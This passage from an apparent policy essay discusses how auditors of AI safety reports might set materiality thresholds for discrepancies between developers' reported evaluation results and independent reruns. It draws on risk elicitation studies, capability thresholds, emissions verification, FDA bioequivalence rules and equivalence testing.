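The usual way to translate a score into a risk is to ask experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how they estimate each quantity in a risk model, such as the chance that one step of an attack succeeds, for AI models at five levels of ability. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes an early trial in which cybersecurity experts considered a criminal group trying to develop and deploy malware. Forecasters had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%. The experts raised this to between 30% and 35% if the group used the AI models of the time, and to between 40% and 65% if it used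 a model that could solve essentially everything in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises.

The experts worked in two groups, which disagreed about what the exercises measure. One group thought that an AI able to solve hard exercises would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other thought that real malware development was too messy for the exercises to reveal much about it. More precise Cybench scores would not settle that disagreement.

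The individual answers also show that the size of a score gap can be a poor guide to its effect on risk. The experts had to assume that a given exercise was the hardest the AI could solve. Three experts in the more worried group raised their average estimate from 39% to 58% when the exercise changed from one that had taken the fastest human team 123 minutes to one that had taken 244. Their average had fallen slightly at the previous step, from 42 minutes to 123. Only seven experts answered every question, so these averages are rough. Still, an auditor who found that a model could solve one more exercise than the developer reported would need to know which exercise it was.

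### How wide the estimates are

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended this work to nine kinds of cyberattack and estimated the yearly losses in dollars. Nine human experts assessed one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulating five different experts, assessed all the scenarios. For the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The two groups' probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but their estimates differed much more for quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, which correspond to $N$ and $h$. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

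Anterola and colleagues calculate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, would add $67.9 billion a year to the global cost of cybercrime. They start from an estimated cost of $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The added cost is proportional to this estimate, so the interval alone gives a range of about $14 billion to $136 billion. The other inputs are also uncertain, and the calculation leaves out any help that AI gives to defenders.

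That was precise enough to support their main conclusion, that the added harm would exceed $1 billion a year (a reference point taken from California law), but it is much too imprecise for setting a materiality threshold. A threshold of 1 pp based on the central estimate would be 5 pp at the low end of the interval and 0.5 pp at the high end. If they had started from the $16.6 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI in 2024, the threshold would have been 30 pp.

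Estimates of biological risk vary even more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists for the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

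*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* links a similar forecast to a test score. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models had several new capabilities. One of these was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The forecast includes the effect of reaching the virologists' level, but not the effect of gaining or losing a few points elsewhere on the scale.

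### Measuring what people can do

For capability tests, a better starting point than a quiz is an uplift trial, which compares people who have access to an AI model with people who don't. The non-profit Active Site ran one with 153 novices, who spent up to eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus. The three core tasks were completed by 6.6% of those with only the internet and 5.2% of those who also had AI models from mid-2025, a difference that was not statistically significant. The people Parry and colleagues surveyed had made a median prediction of 27% for the AI group, and the virologists among them had predicted 40%. Today's models are far more capable, so the trial is weak evidence of how much they would help, but it shows that expert guesses about practical success can be very unreliable.

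The same survey can be used to make a crude conversion from trial error to harm. Respondents' median forecast of yearly outbreak risk was 0.7% if a future trial found a 25% success rate with AI and 5% without, and 0.3% if both groups were near 5%. That is a difference of 0.02 pp in yearly risk for each percentage point of success. If an outbreak killed 100,000 people, an error of 1 pp in the trial's result would correspond to 20 expected deaths a year. That sounds material, but the forecasts vary enormously, and respondents were judging what such a trial would reveal about AI in general, not the effect of a single model. The trial also couldn't have detected an error of 1 pp, because the standard error of the difference was about 3.8 pp if its two groups were about equal in size.

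In *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, Kim and Potluri (2025) try to convert biosecurity evaluation results into expected casualties per incident. This would give an auditor something like $h$, but the auditor would still need the number of incidents.

Another option is to define materiality on the scale of the uplift. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks on paper, with or without an unreleased AI model. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. Uplift counted as material if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revisions of old ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard, although experts rated 69% of the AI's instruction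 on chemical weapons as expert-level or better.

The 10% threshold is as arbitrary as the accountants' 5%, and it works badly for rare outcomes. By the lowest of the graders' averages, the AI-assisted biological plans had a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. Even a rise from zero to 2.6% would have fallen far short of 10 points.

An auditor who wants to check an uplift figure needs the numbers behind it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that system cards give scores for people alone, for the AI alone and for both together, with confidence intervals. If a rerun finds less uplift than the developer reported, the auditor can use these scores to see whether the AI did worse or the people without it did better.

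### Asking whether a decision would change

In the second approach, the auditor asks whether anyone would have decided differently with the corrected result, which requires no estimate of harm. For example, the developer might have withheld the model, added safeguards or put the model in a higher risk class. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies with such policies, nine of which define capability thresholds that call for stronger protections.

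Suppose a developer's policy requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 80 or more on a hacking test. A higher score means a more dangerous model, so a positive gap again means that the model is less safe than reported. These scores are invented:

| Model | Reported | Rerun | Gap | Does the decision change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 79.5 | 80.5 | +1 | Yes, it needs the safeguards |
| B | 30 | 40 | +10 | No |
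| C | 82 | 79 | −3 | Yes, it doesn't need them |

If the rerun scores are correct, the 1-point error for model A is material and the 10-point error for model B is not. The materiality threshold is the distance from the reported score to the line, which is 0.5 points for A and 50 for B. The line between profit and loss has the same effect in accounting. The error for model C is also material, but its consequence is different, since the developer may have restricted a useful product unnecessarily.

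Anterola and colleagues propose a capability threshold for cyberattacks, based on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a fixed computing budget and number of attempts. The UK AI Security Institute first reported that Mythos Preview had succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and later reported 6 of 10. The two results differ by 30 percentage points, but both are above the threshold.

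A difference between 0 and 1 success in 10 attempts would change the decision. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of an exact confidence interval to be above zero so that the outcome doesn't depend on one lucky attempt, but a single success is enough to meet that requirement. With 1 success in 10, the interval starts at about 0.25%. If a model's true success rate is 10%, two honest testers who each make ten attempts will reach different decisions about 45% of the time.

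This is a general weakness of thresholds based on distance. As the reported score approaches the line, the threshold shrinks towards zero, until no test is precise enough to check it. A developer can reduce the harm from such errors by acting early. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as highly capable in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence. If the developer in the example added safeguards at 75 instead of 80, a small error could still change the decision, but a model wrongly scored below 75 would probably still have a true score below 80.

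Most companies define their risk thresholds in words, so the auditor also has to find out which scores the decision depended on. METR notes that only two of the policies, xAI's and Magic's, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Before the rerun, the auditor can ask the developer which results mattered most and how high each would have had to be to change the decision. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to define measurable risk tiers, so signatories should already have part of the answer.

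### Large errors far from the line

The obvious objection is that this approach excuses careless work on any model that scores well below the level that requires safeguards. The developer of model B could report 30 for a model that scores 79, and the error would count as immaterial because neither score requires safeguards.

One reply is that later decisions also depend on the reported score. Suppose the model before B scored 20. If B's reported score is 30, the developer would see progress of 10 points per model and expect to reach 80 after five more models. If B really scored 40, progress is 20 points per model, and only two more are needed. A developer that relied on the wrong trend could start building its safeguards too late.

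But almost any number might affect some later decision, so this reply, taken too far, would make every error material. A reasonable compromise is to use the distance to the line when it is small and a fixed cap when it is large. The cap could be the error that brings the expected crossing forward by one model. For B this is only 2 points, because with a true score of 32, progress would be 12 points per model and the fourth model after B would reach 80. A forecast from two scores is unreliable, so a longer series would give a more reliable cap.

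A second problem is that companies choose their own thresholds and may not set one for every risk. In April 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High for cybersecurity, which led to additional safeguards. The model had completed the simulated network attack in 2 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview did better, but according to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic's policy had no cybersecurity threshold, so the result triggered nothing under it. If an auditor considered only that policy, no error in Mythos Preview's cybersecurity results could have been material, however large. To avoid rewarding a developer for not setting a threshold, the auditor can use one that the developer doesn't control, such as a legal ceiling, a limit in a customer's contract or a competitor's published threshold.

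## Changing the threshold with the severity of harm

A gap of 1.5 percentage points matters more if the requests are about nerve agents than if they are about fake concert tickets. An auditor would naturally set a smaller materiality threshold for the worse harm. The auditor can also accept less risk of a wrong verdict or check more deeply, and sometimes one of those helps more.

### Threshold, error rate or depth

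The threshold should shrink when the same gap causes more harm. The formula $m = T/(N \times h)$ already does this, since a larger harm per failure, $h$, gives a smaller threshold, $m$.

The accepted error rate is the chance of clearing a result whose true gap is material. Suppose the threshold is 1 pp and the standard error of the gap is 0.3 pp. An auditor who accepts a 5% chance of clearing a true gap of 1 pp can clear measured gaps up to about 0.5 pp. If the auditor accepts only a 1% chance, that limit falls to 0.3 pp. The lower limit lets fewer material gaps through, but it also fails a larger share of accurate reports unless both sides run larger tests.

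Lowering both the threshold and the error rate for more severe harms can count severity twice. If the thresholds come from the formula, a gap exactly at the threshold causes $T$ units of extra harm a year in every category, so wrongly clearing it does equal harm in each. A lower error rate does make sense for harm that nobody can catch in time, because nobody will get a chance to correct the verdict. The first sign of a mistake about a weapon could be an attack, whereas the developer's logs might reveal a mistake about fraud after a month, when only a twelfth of the year's extra harm has happened.

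Neither change helps if the rerun repeats the developer's own mistake. An auditor who only repeated Meta's hacking test, for instance, would also have got a low score, and would not have found out at any threshold how well the same model could do with better tools. For tests of dangerous capabilities, the auditor should therefore usually use any extra effort to test more deeply, with stronger elicitation and access to a version of the model without safeguards, for example. Brundage and colleagues also vary depth, recommending their second assurance level for the most advanced developers and the first for frontier AI in general.

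### A severe category beside a mild one

The mild category is the one from the expected-harm example. In the severe category, people make far fewer attempts, but each failure does far more harm. All the numbers are invented.

| | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year ($N$) | 200,000 | 2,000 |
| Harm per failure ($h$) | 1 unit | 2,000 units |
| Extra harm that readers would accept ($T$) | 2,000 units | 2,000 units |
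| Materiality threshold ($m$) | 1 pp | 0.05 pp |
| Extra failures a year at the threshold | 2,000 | 1 |
| Extra harm a year from a gap of 1.5 pp | 3,000 units | 60,000 units |

A severe failure does 2,000 times as much harm as a mild one, but its threshold is only 20 times as strict because people make a hundredth as many attempts to elicit it. An auditor who divided the 1 pp threshold for mild failures by 2,000 alone would get 0.0005 pp, which allows one extra severe failure per century.

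Even a threshold of 0.05 pp is too strict for a test of ordinary size. In a test of 1,000 requests, each failure adds 0.1 pp to the failure rate, so a single failure more than the developer reported would exceed the threshold. If the true failure rate is 0.2% and both sides send 1,000 fresh requests, the auditor will find more failures than the developer about 40% of the time by chance. If auditors called all of those discrepancies material, readers would soon ignore them.

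That procedure mistakenly compares the threshold with the measured gap, when the threshold applies to the true gap. One extra failure in 1,000 requests is very weak evidence about a true gap of 0.05 pp. The auditor should say that the test is too small to show whether the true gap exceeds the threshold, which is useful for readers to know about a severe category.

Still, a threshold isn't much use if it always leads to "too small to tell". When the auditor can't run a large enough test, it can read each failure instead of relying on the rate. Suppose the developer reported that its two failures were vague, but the auditor's third failure is a complete set of instructions for making a nerve agent. That reply is important whatever the rate, because it shows that the model can produce such instructions and that its safeguards can let them through.

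### Inverse proportion, tiers or a steeper rule

The formula makes the threshold inversely proportional to $N \times h$. This schedule is the easiest to defend because it allows the same amount of unreported harm in every category. But it depends on estimates that can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and a developer could spend weeks arguing that $h$ is 1,500 rather than 2,000.

Fixed tiers avoid most of that argument. An auditor could set the threshold at 1 pp when $N \times h$ is at most 200,000 units, 0.1 pp up to 2 million and 0.01 pp up to 20 million. The formula gives these thresholds at the top of each tier, so no category allows more than $T$ if the estimates are right. But the threshold changes tenfold at each boundary, so a developer whose category is just above 2 million has a strong reason to argue that it belongs just below.

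A steeper rule gives extra weight to harm that comes all at once:

$$m = \frac{T}{N \times h^a}, \qquad a > 1$$

With $a = 1.2$, one failure that does 2,000 units of harm counts as much as about 9,100 failures that do one unit each. This is how the three schedules compare, with a middle category added:

| Category | $N$ | $h$ | Inverse proportion | Tiers | Steeper rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
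| Mild | 200,000 | 1 | 1 pp | 1 pp | 1 pp |
| Middle | 20,000 | 50 | 0.2 pp | 0.1 pp | 0.09 pp |
| Severe | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.05 pp | 0.01 pp | 0.01 pp |

There is no evidence for using an exponent of 1.2 in the steeper rule rather than 1.1 or 1.5, and the result depends on the unit of harm. If the auditor measured the same harm in units a thousandth of the size, every threshold would become about four times as strict, so the auditor would have to fix both the unit and the exponent in advance.

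Tiers are probably the best choice for now, because estimates of $N \times h$ are rarely good enough to support anything finer. An auditor could define the top tier using a law instead of the developer's categories. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that this 2025 state law on advanced AI defines catastrophic risk to include contributing to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

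### Should $T$ stay the same?

A constant $T$ treats 2,000 units of harm as equally bad whether they come from 2,000 small frauds or one disaster. The argument for a constant threshold is that a unit of harm should count the same wherever it happens. If auditors spend most of their budget reducing unreported harm from weapons by a few units, they may miss thousands of units of harm from fraud.

However, harm from one event may not add up so simply. Death is irreversible, unlike a fraud loss that a bank can refund, and an attack that overwhelms hospitals does more damage than the same injuries spread over a year. Estimates of $h$ also tend to be less reliable for severe harms, so a threshold based on them is more likely to be much too loose.

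The auditor can include many of these effects in $h$, for example by counting the patients whom the overwhelmed hospitals couldn't treat. It seems reasonable to lower $T$ only for the effects that $h$ leaves out, and to state by how much. An auditor who raises $h$, lowers $T$, adds an exponent and cuts the error rate, all because the harm is irreversible, counts irreversibility four times, and the resulting threshold will be hard to justify.

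The limit also has to cover all the categories together. A report with ten categories that each allow 2,000 units could leave readers unaware of up to 20,000 units of harm. If they would accept only 2,000 in total, an equal split gives each category 200, and the thresholds fall to 0.1 pp for the mild category and 0.005 pp for the severe one. Financial auditors set tolerable misstatement below overall materiality for the same reason. An equal split is stricter than necessary, though, because ten gaps are unlikely to all reach their thresholds in the same direction.

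### Carbon emissions and carbon credits

Regulators in other fields vary their thresholds with the stakes. In the EU's emissions trading system, factories, power stations and airlines must surrender an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, so a company that understates its emissions saves money. Independent verifiers check the companies' reports under rules that set materiality at 5% of reported emissions for smaller sites and 2% for the largest (EUR-Lex, 2025). *Article 19 Categorisation of installations, source streams and emission sources*, from the UK's version of a related regulation, sets the boundary at 500,000 tonnes a year.

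The Clean Development Mechanism, a UN scheme, gave projects in developing countries credits for reducing emissions. The UNFCCC's *Materiality standard under the clean development mechanism* (2011), a draft decision from the UN climate conference in Durban, sets five thresholds at which an error is material. The threshold is 10% for a class of very small projects and 5% for other small-scale projects. For large projects, it is 2% up to 300,000 tonnes a year, 1% between 300,000 and 500,000 tonnes, and 0.5% above 500,000 tonnes.

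Converting the percentages to tonnes shows how differently the two schedules work:

| Tonnes a year | EU level | Error allowed | Carbon-credit level | Error allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 5% | 10,000 t | 2% | 4,000 t |
| 400,000 | 5% | 20,000 t | 1% | 4,000 t |
| 600,000 | 2% | 12,000 t | 0.5% | 3,000 t |
| 5,000,000 | 2% | 100,000 t | 0.5% | 25,000 t |

For projects between 200,000 and 600,000 tonnes, the carbon-credit scale comes close to a constant $T$. The EU levels don't, since a site that emits 5 million tonnes is allowed ten times the error of one that emits 200,000. At one boundary in the EU schedule, the allowed error also drops from 25,000 to 10,000 tonnes. However, a site's category depends on its average verified emissions in the previous trading period, so an operator can't get a looser threshold by understating this year's figure. An AI auditor could similarly assign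 each test to a tier before seeing the developer's results.

The EU articles don't explain the choice of 5% and 2%, though the obvious reason is that 5% of a large site's emissions is a lot of carbon. The UNFCCC draft says a materiality standard could simplify the process but should not harm "environmental integrity". It also requires the thresholds to be reviewed within a year of being introduced, using the data reported by then. AI auditors would benefit from a similar review, since their first thresholds will be partly guesswork.

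In *Submission to call for input*, its response to an earlier draft, the campaign group CDM Watch objected to exempting any error, whether of one tonne or 1,000. Buyers can use the credits to emit more at home, so each credit issued by mistake adds to global emissions. If there had to be thresholds, the group wanted 0.2% for projects above 500,000 tonnes, 1% for other large projects and 3% for small ones.

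The EU rules largely meet this objection while keeping a threshold. An operator must correct every misstatement the verifier reports, however small, and materiality matters only for errors that remain uncorrected. The verifier may also treat an error below 5% or 2% as material because of its nature or circumstances. An AI developer could likewise correct a miscounted reply without anyone deciding whether it was material.

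Both schemes vary the threshold with the size of the site or project, but they require the same level of confidence from the verifier, "reasonable" assurance, at every size. The EU scheme also varies the depth of verification slightly, by letting verifiers skip visits to some lower-emission sites. These are precedents for adjusting to scale rather than severity. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so a larger site resembles a larger $N$, not a larger $h$.

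### Drugs for which small differences are dangerous

Drug regulation offers a closer parallel to setting thresholds by severity. To sell a generic drug in the US, a company has to show that the generic delivers about as much of the drug to the blood as the brand-name version does. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires the ratio of the two amounts to be between 80% and 125%, after allowing for chance.

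Some drugs need tighter limits because a small difference in dose or blood concentration may lead to serious treatment failures or side effects. Wenlei Jiang (2019), in *FDA Q&A*, calls these narrow therapeutic index drugs. One is warfarin, which prevents blood clots. The FDA's *Draft Guidance on Warfarin Sodium* (2026) notes that doctors adjust its dose in steps of 10% to 25%, so switching to a generic that delivered 20% less could cancel out a deliberate increase. The FDA tightens the limits on how much of the drug a tablet contains from 90–110% of the stated amount to 95–105%.

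Schuirmann (2023), in *Statistical Methods for Narrow Therapeutic Index and Highly Variable Drug Products*, explains how the FDA narrows the 80–125% range. If $R$ is the average ratio of generic to brand, the requirement is

$$|\ln R| < \frac{\ln(1/0.9)}{0.10}\,\sigma$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much the brand's level in the blood varies when the same person takes it more than once. At $\sigma = 0.10$, $R$ must be between 90% and 111%. At 0.05, the limits are about 95% and 105%. They widen as $\sigma$ grows, but the generic must always meet the ordinary limits of 80% and 125% too.

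The FDA also requires a deeper study, in which each volunteer takes both versions twice so that researchers can check whether the generic varies much more than the brand within the same person. But the error rate usually stays at 5%, as for ordinary drugs, according to the FDA's 2022 draft statistical guidance, which it finalized in May 2026 (FDA, 2026). None of these three regulators responds to higher stakes by demanding more statistical confidence. That doesn't prove they are right, but it suggests that changing the threshold and the depth is easier in practice than changing the confidence level.

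These limits also provide some evidence that strict thresholds don't flag everything. *Analysis on the Impact of U.S. FDA's Narrow Therapeutic Index Bioequivalence Criteria* (Anim Anno, Mina and colleagues, 2025) surveyed applications for such generics submitted from 2013 to 2022. Of the 175 studies of the deeper kind, 20 failed, or about one in nine, and 18 of those missed only the tighter limit, so they would have passed under the ordinary rules. The true failure rate is probably higher, because companies may not have applied with products they expected to fail.

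Critics mostly object to the cost and inconsistency of the limits. *Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the four-period studies take longer and cost much more, which may delay cheaper medicines. The European Medicines Agency narrows the range for total exposure to 90–111%, Canada uses 90–112% and Taiwan keeps 80–125%, so the same generic could pass in one place and fail in another. Similarly, if AI auditors rate severity differently, one could accept a discrepancy that another would reject.

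Liu and colleagues also describe "biocreep", in which two generics are each close enough to the brand but not to each other. If one delivers 90% as much of the drug as the brand and another 111%, a patient who switches from the first to the second gets 23% more. Something similar can happen when readers compare AI models. If one developer overstates its model's failure rate by 0.9 pp and another understates its model's rate by 0.9 pp, both errors are below a 1 pp threshold, but the reported difference between the two rates is wrong by 1.8 pp.

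Paixao, Garcia Arieta and colleagues (2024), in *A Two-Way Proposal for the Determination of Bioequivalence*, criticise the EU's fixed range because companies need larger trials to meet it when a drug's level in patients' blood varies a lot. They propose scaling the limits to the drug's variability, as the FDA does. This has a medical justification, because if a brand-name drug proved safe and effective even though its level varied widely, a small shift in the average probably won't hurt patients. But the noise in an AI evaluation doesn't show how much error its readers can tolerate, so an AI auditor should copy the fixed range.

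### When the model is safer than reported

A negative gap means the developer made its model look more dangerous than it is. There is a good case for applying the same threshold in both directions. Readers have a wrong number either way, and an overstated one might lead a hospital to reject the model that would have served it best. Overstating danger can also benefit the developer, which can report 3% when the true rate is 2%, then report 2% for its next model and take credit for an improvement that never happened.

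The case for a looser threshold when a developer overstates risk is that the harm is usually smaller and easier to reverse. A developer that adds unnecessary safeguards or delays a release bears much of the cost itself, so it has a strong incentive to find the mistake. Equal thresholds could also penalize developers for being cautious. Anthropic deliberately grades replies strictly, so an auditor with a more lenient judge might conclude that the company had overstated its failure rate. On a capability test, an auditor may get a lower score only because its elicitation was weaker.

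Existing rules depend on which direction of error does harm. The UNFCCC draft counts only errors that overstate a project's emission reductions, and CDM Watch thought projects were unlikely to understate them. The limits for warfarin apply in both directions, because too much can cause bleeding and too little can let clots form. The FDA's statistical guidance also covers opioids made harder to abuse, such as tablets that are difficult to crush and snort. A generic version only has to deter abuse at least as well as the brand-name drug.

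Safety results fall between the warfarin and opioid cases. Overstating danger does some harm, but usually less than understating it, so a separate, looser threshold for negative gaps seems right. The auditor can base it on the decisions the error could change. If the legal ceiling is 3%, reporting a true rate of 2.5% as 3.5% is a material error because it would keep a lawful product off the market. If the ceiling were 10%, the same error could go in a footnote. The looser threshold shouldn't cover deliberate exaggeration, which may be material whatever its size.

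### Would developers stop publishing severe results?

A very strict threshold could leave the public with less information about the worst harms. If a discrepancy of 0.05 percentage points in the failure rate on bioweapons requests could be found to be a material error, a developer could avoid that risk by not publishing the rate. Developers can already keep such results private, as Anthropic did with some of its bioweapons results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though not necessarily for this reason.

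The most direct answer is to make publication compulsory. California's SB 53 partly does this by requiring developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results before deploying a covered model. But the summary might not include the failure rate, and the law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations.

A regulator could also require the full results in confidence. The FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026) explains that makers of generic drugs must submit every bioequivalence study of the same formulation to the agency, including the failed ones. A similar rule for AI wouldn't inform the public, but it would give the regulator the severe results that developers choose not to publish.

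Auditors can also discourage omissions without a new law. Under the EU's emissions rules, a verifier can't call a report satisfactory if the operator withholds information the verifier needs. An auditor of AI safety reports could likewise refuse to clear one that gives precise figures for spam but none for biological weapons.

Developers can protect themselves by claiming only what their tests support. Suppose a developer sends 1,000 severe requests and finds no failures. If it reports a failure rate of 0%, two failures in a rerun of the same size would look like an error. It could instead report, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.3%, which would be consistent with those two failures. This claim is less impressive, since a rate of 0.3% would mean six failures a year in the severe category and 12,000 units of harm, but readers can see from it how much harm the test was too small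 to rule out.

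## Testing the gap against the threshold

A materiality threshold applies to the true gap, so an auditor who has measured a gap of 1.5 percentage points still has to allow for chance. The usual tool is a significance test, which doesn't use the materiality threshold.

### Significance as a threshold

In a significance test, the p-value is the probability of getting a gap at least as large as the measured one if there is no true difference. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. The gap in the running example is 2.05 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of 0.04, so it is barely significant.

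Epoch AI used a test of this kind to check what developers report on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. GPQA measures capability rather than safety, but the comparison has the same form as an independent rerun. For each of eight developers, the institute took the best-performing model it had tested itself, treated its own score as the true average, and tested whether the reported score was too far away. The last column below is 1.96 times the standard error, the smallest difference that would have been significant:

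| Model | Reported | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Standard error | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
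| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | 5.3 |

None of the differences was significant, and Epoch AI took this as a sign that systematic overestimation is rare. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* makes the stronger claim that developers' scores on this benchmark "match the results of independent runs".

The test was too weak to support that for any single model. It would not have flagged a measured difference smaller than roughly 4 to 6 points. If Anthropic had overstated Opus 4.1's score by 3 points, the test would have detected it only about 15% of the time.

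The eight results are more informative together. The average overstatement is 0.7 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of that average is about 1.0, which rules out an average much above 2.2 points. So the data give some support to Epoch AI's conclusion about developers in general, but much less to the idea that each score is accurate.

The standard errors are also larger than they needed to be. DeepSeek R1's standard error of 3.2 points matches the formula for a fresh sample of 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond. But the developers and Epoch AI used the same questions, so much of that variation should cancel out in the difference between their scores.

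Larger discrepancies occur. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs, with an uncertainty of 3 points. The eight-model comparison omits this model because it includes only one per developer.

### Significant but trivial, and the reverse

With enough data, a significance test has the opposite fault, because it can flag gaps too small to matter. *When LLMs get significantly worse* compares a language model with a compressed version of it. Compression lowered accuracy by 0.79 percentage points across several datasets, with a p-value of 0.000017. The drop is almost certainly real, but many users would accept it for a model that needs less memory. An auditor who treated every significant gap as material would most often fault the developers who ran the largest tests, because larger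 tests can detect smaller gaps.

Facts can also be material without being statistically significant, as the Supreme Court held in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011). Matrixx sold Zicam, a cold remedy that brought in about 70% of its revenue. Cooley's *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Line Test for Materiality in Life Sciences* describes how the company forecast revenue growth of 50% to 80% while it knew of dozens of reports that Zicam users had lost their sense of smell. Matrixx hadn't disclosed that two of those users had sued. When investors sued, the company argued that the reports were immaterial because they didn't show a statistically significant link to the drug.

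The justices unanimously rejected this argument, according to SCOTUSblog's *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*. Doctors and regulators act on evidence that isn't statistically significant, so a reasonable investor might too. The Court wanted judges to consider the source, content and context of such reports. It added that statistical significance is still relevant but "not dispositive of every case", and that reports aren't material merely because they exist.

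Bloomberg Law's *Trapped in the Matrixx* argues for a narrow reading of what the Court said about proving causation. There is good reason to be cautious about applying the case to failure rates. Doctors report the patients they happen to notice, and nobody counts everyone who used the product without trouble, so there may be no rate to test. A safety evaluation, by contrast, has a known number of requests, so an auditor who ignored the statistics would discard useful evidence. *Matrixx* is a closer precedent for a single alarming reply, such as the nerve-agent instructions in the earlier example, where one extra failure in 1,000 was far from statistically significant.

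### The equivalence test

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the true gap is at least as large as the materiality threshold, rather than zero. The auditor clears the result only if the data make that assumption implausible. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), which uses the method to compare translation scores, points out that this shifts the burden of proof: "Equivalence must be demonstrated."

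The main concern with a safety result is that the developer overstated safety, so a one-sided version is enough:

1. Before the rerun, the auditor fixes the threshold $m$ and an error rate, usually 5%.
2. After the rerun, it calculates the gap $d$ and the standard error of the gap, $SE$.
3. It calculates a lower bound and an upper bound for the true gap:

$$L = d - 1.645\,SE \qquad \text{and} \qquad U = d + 1.645\,SE$$

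4. If $U$ is below $m$, the gap is within tolerance. If $L$ is above $m$, the gap is material. If $m$ lies between them, the result is unresolved.

The multiplier is 1.645 rather than 1.96 because each bound allows a 5% chance of error on one side only. If the true gap equals the threshold, the auditor will wrongly clear it 5% of the time and wrongly call it larger than the threshold 5% of the time.

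In the running example, $d$ is 1.5 pp and $SE$ is 0.73 pp, so the bounds are about 0.3 and 2.7 pp. The same data can lead to any of the outcomes, depending on the threshold:

| Threshold | Comparison with the bounds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 pp | The lower bound, 0.3 pp, is above it | Material |
| 1 pp | It lies between 0.3 and 2.7 pp | Unresolved |
| 3 pp | The upper bound, 2.7 pp, is below it | Within tolerance |

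At a threshold of 3 pp, the gap is significantly greater than zero and significantly smaller than the threshold, so the auditor has good evidence that the discrepancy is real but too small to matter. At a threshold of 1 pp, the measured gap exceeds the threshold, but a true gap of exactly 1 pp would produce a measured gap of 1.5 pp or more about a quarter of the time.

Most researchers use the two-sided version, which checks that the difference is neither too high nor too low. In *Equivalence Tests*, a primer by the psychologist Daniël Lakens, the researcher sets a lower and an upper limit, runs a one-sided test against each, and can declare the two results equivalent only if both tests succeed. The limits can be different distances from zero, so an auditor who wants a looser threshold for overstated danger could test whether the true gap lies between, say, −3 and +1 pp.

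Applied to the GPQA scores, an equivalence test gives a less comfortable answer than "none significantly different". Suppose an overstatement of 3 points would be material. Only Mistral Large is within tolerance, and the other seven results are unresolved. With a threshold of 5 points, the test clears four of the eight: GPT-5, Grok 4, Qwen 3 and Mistral Large. (Mistral hadn't published a GPQA score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed.)

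Even a clear test result doesn't settle the whole case, because a gap within tolerance can still include an alarming reply or evidence of manipulation. *A statistical assessment of differences and equivalences*, a paper on comparing genetically modified crops with ordinary ones, recommends testing for both difference and equivalence, but warns against letting statistics decide automatically whether a food is safe.

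### Declaring the threshold first

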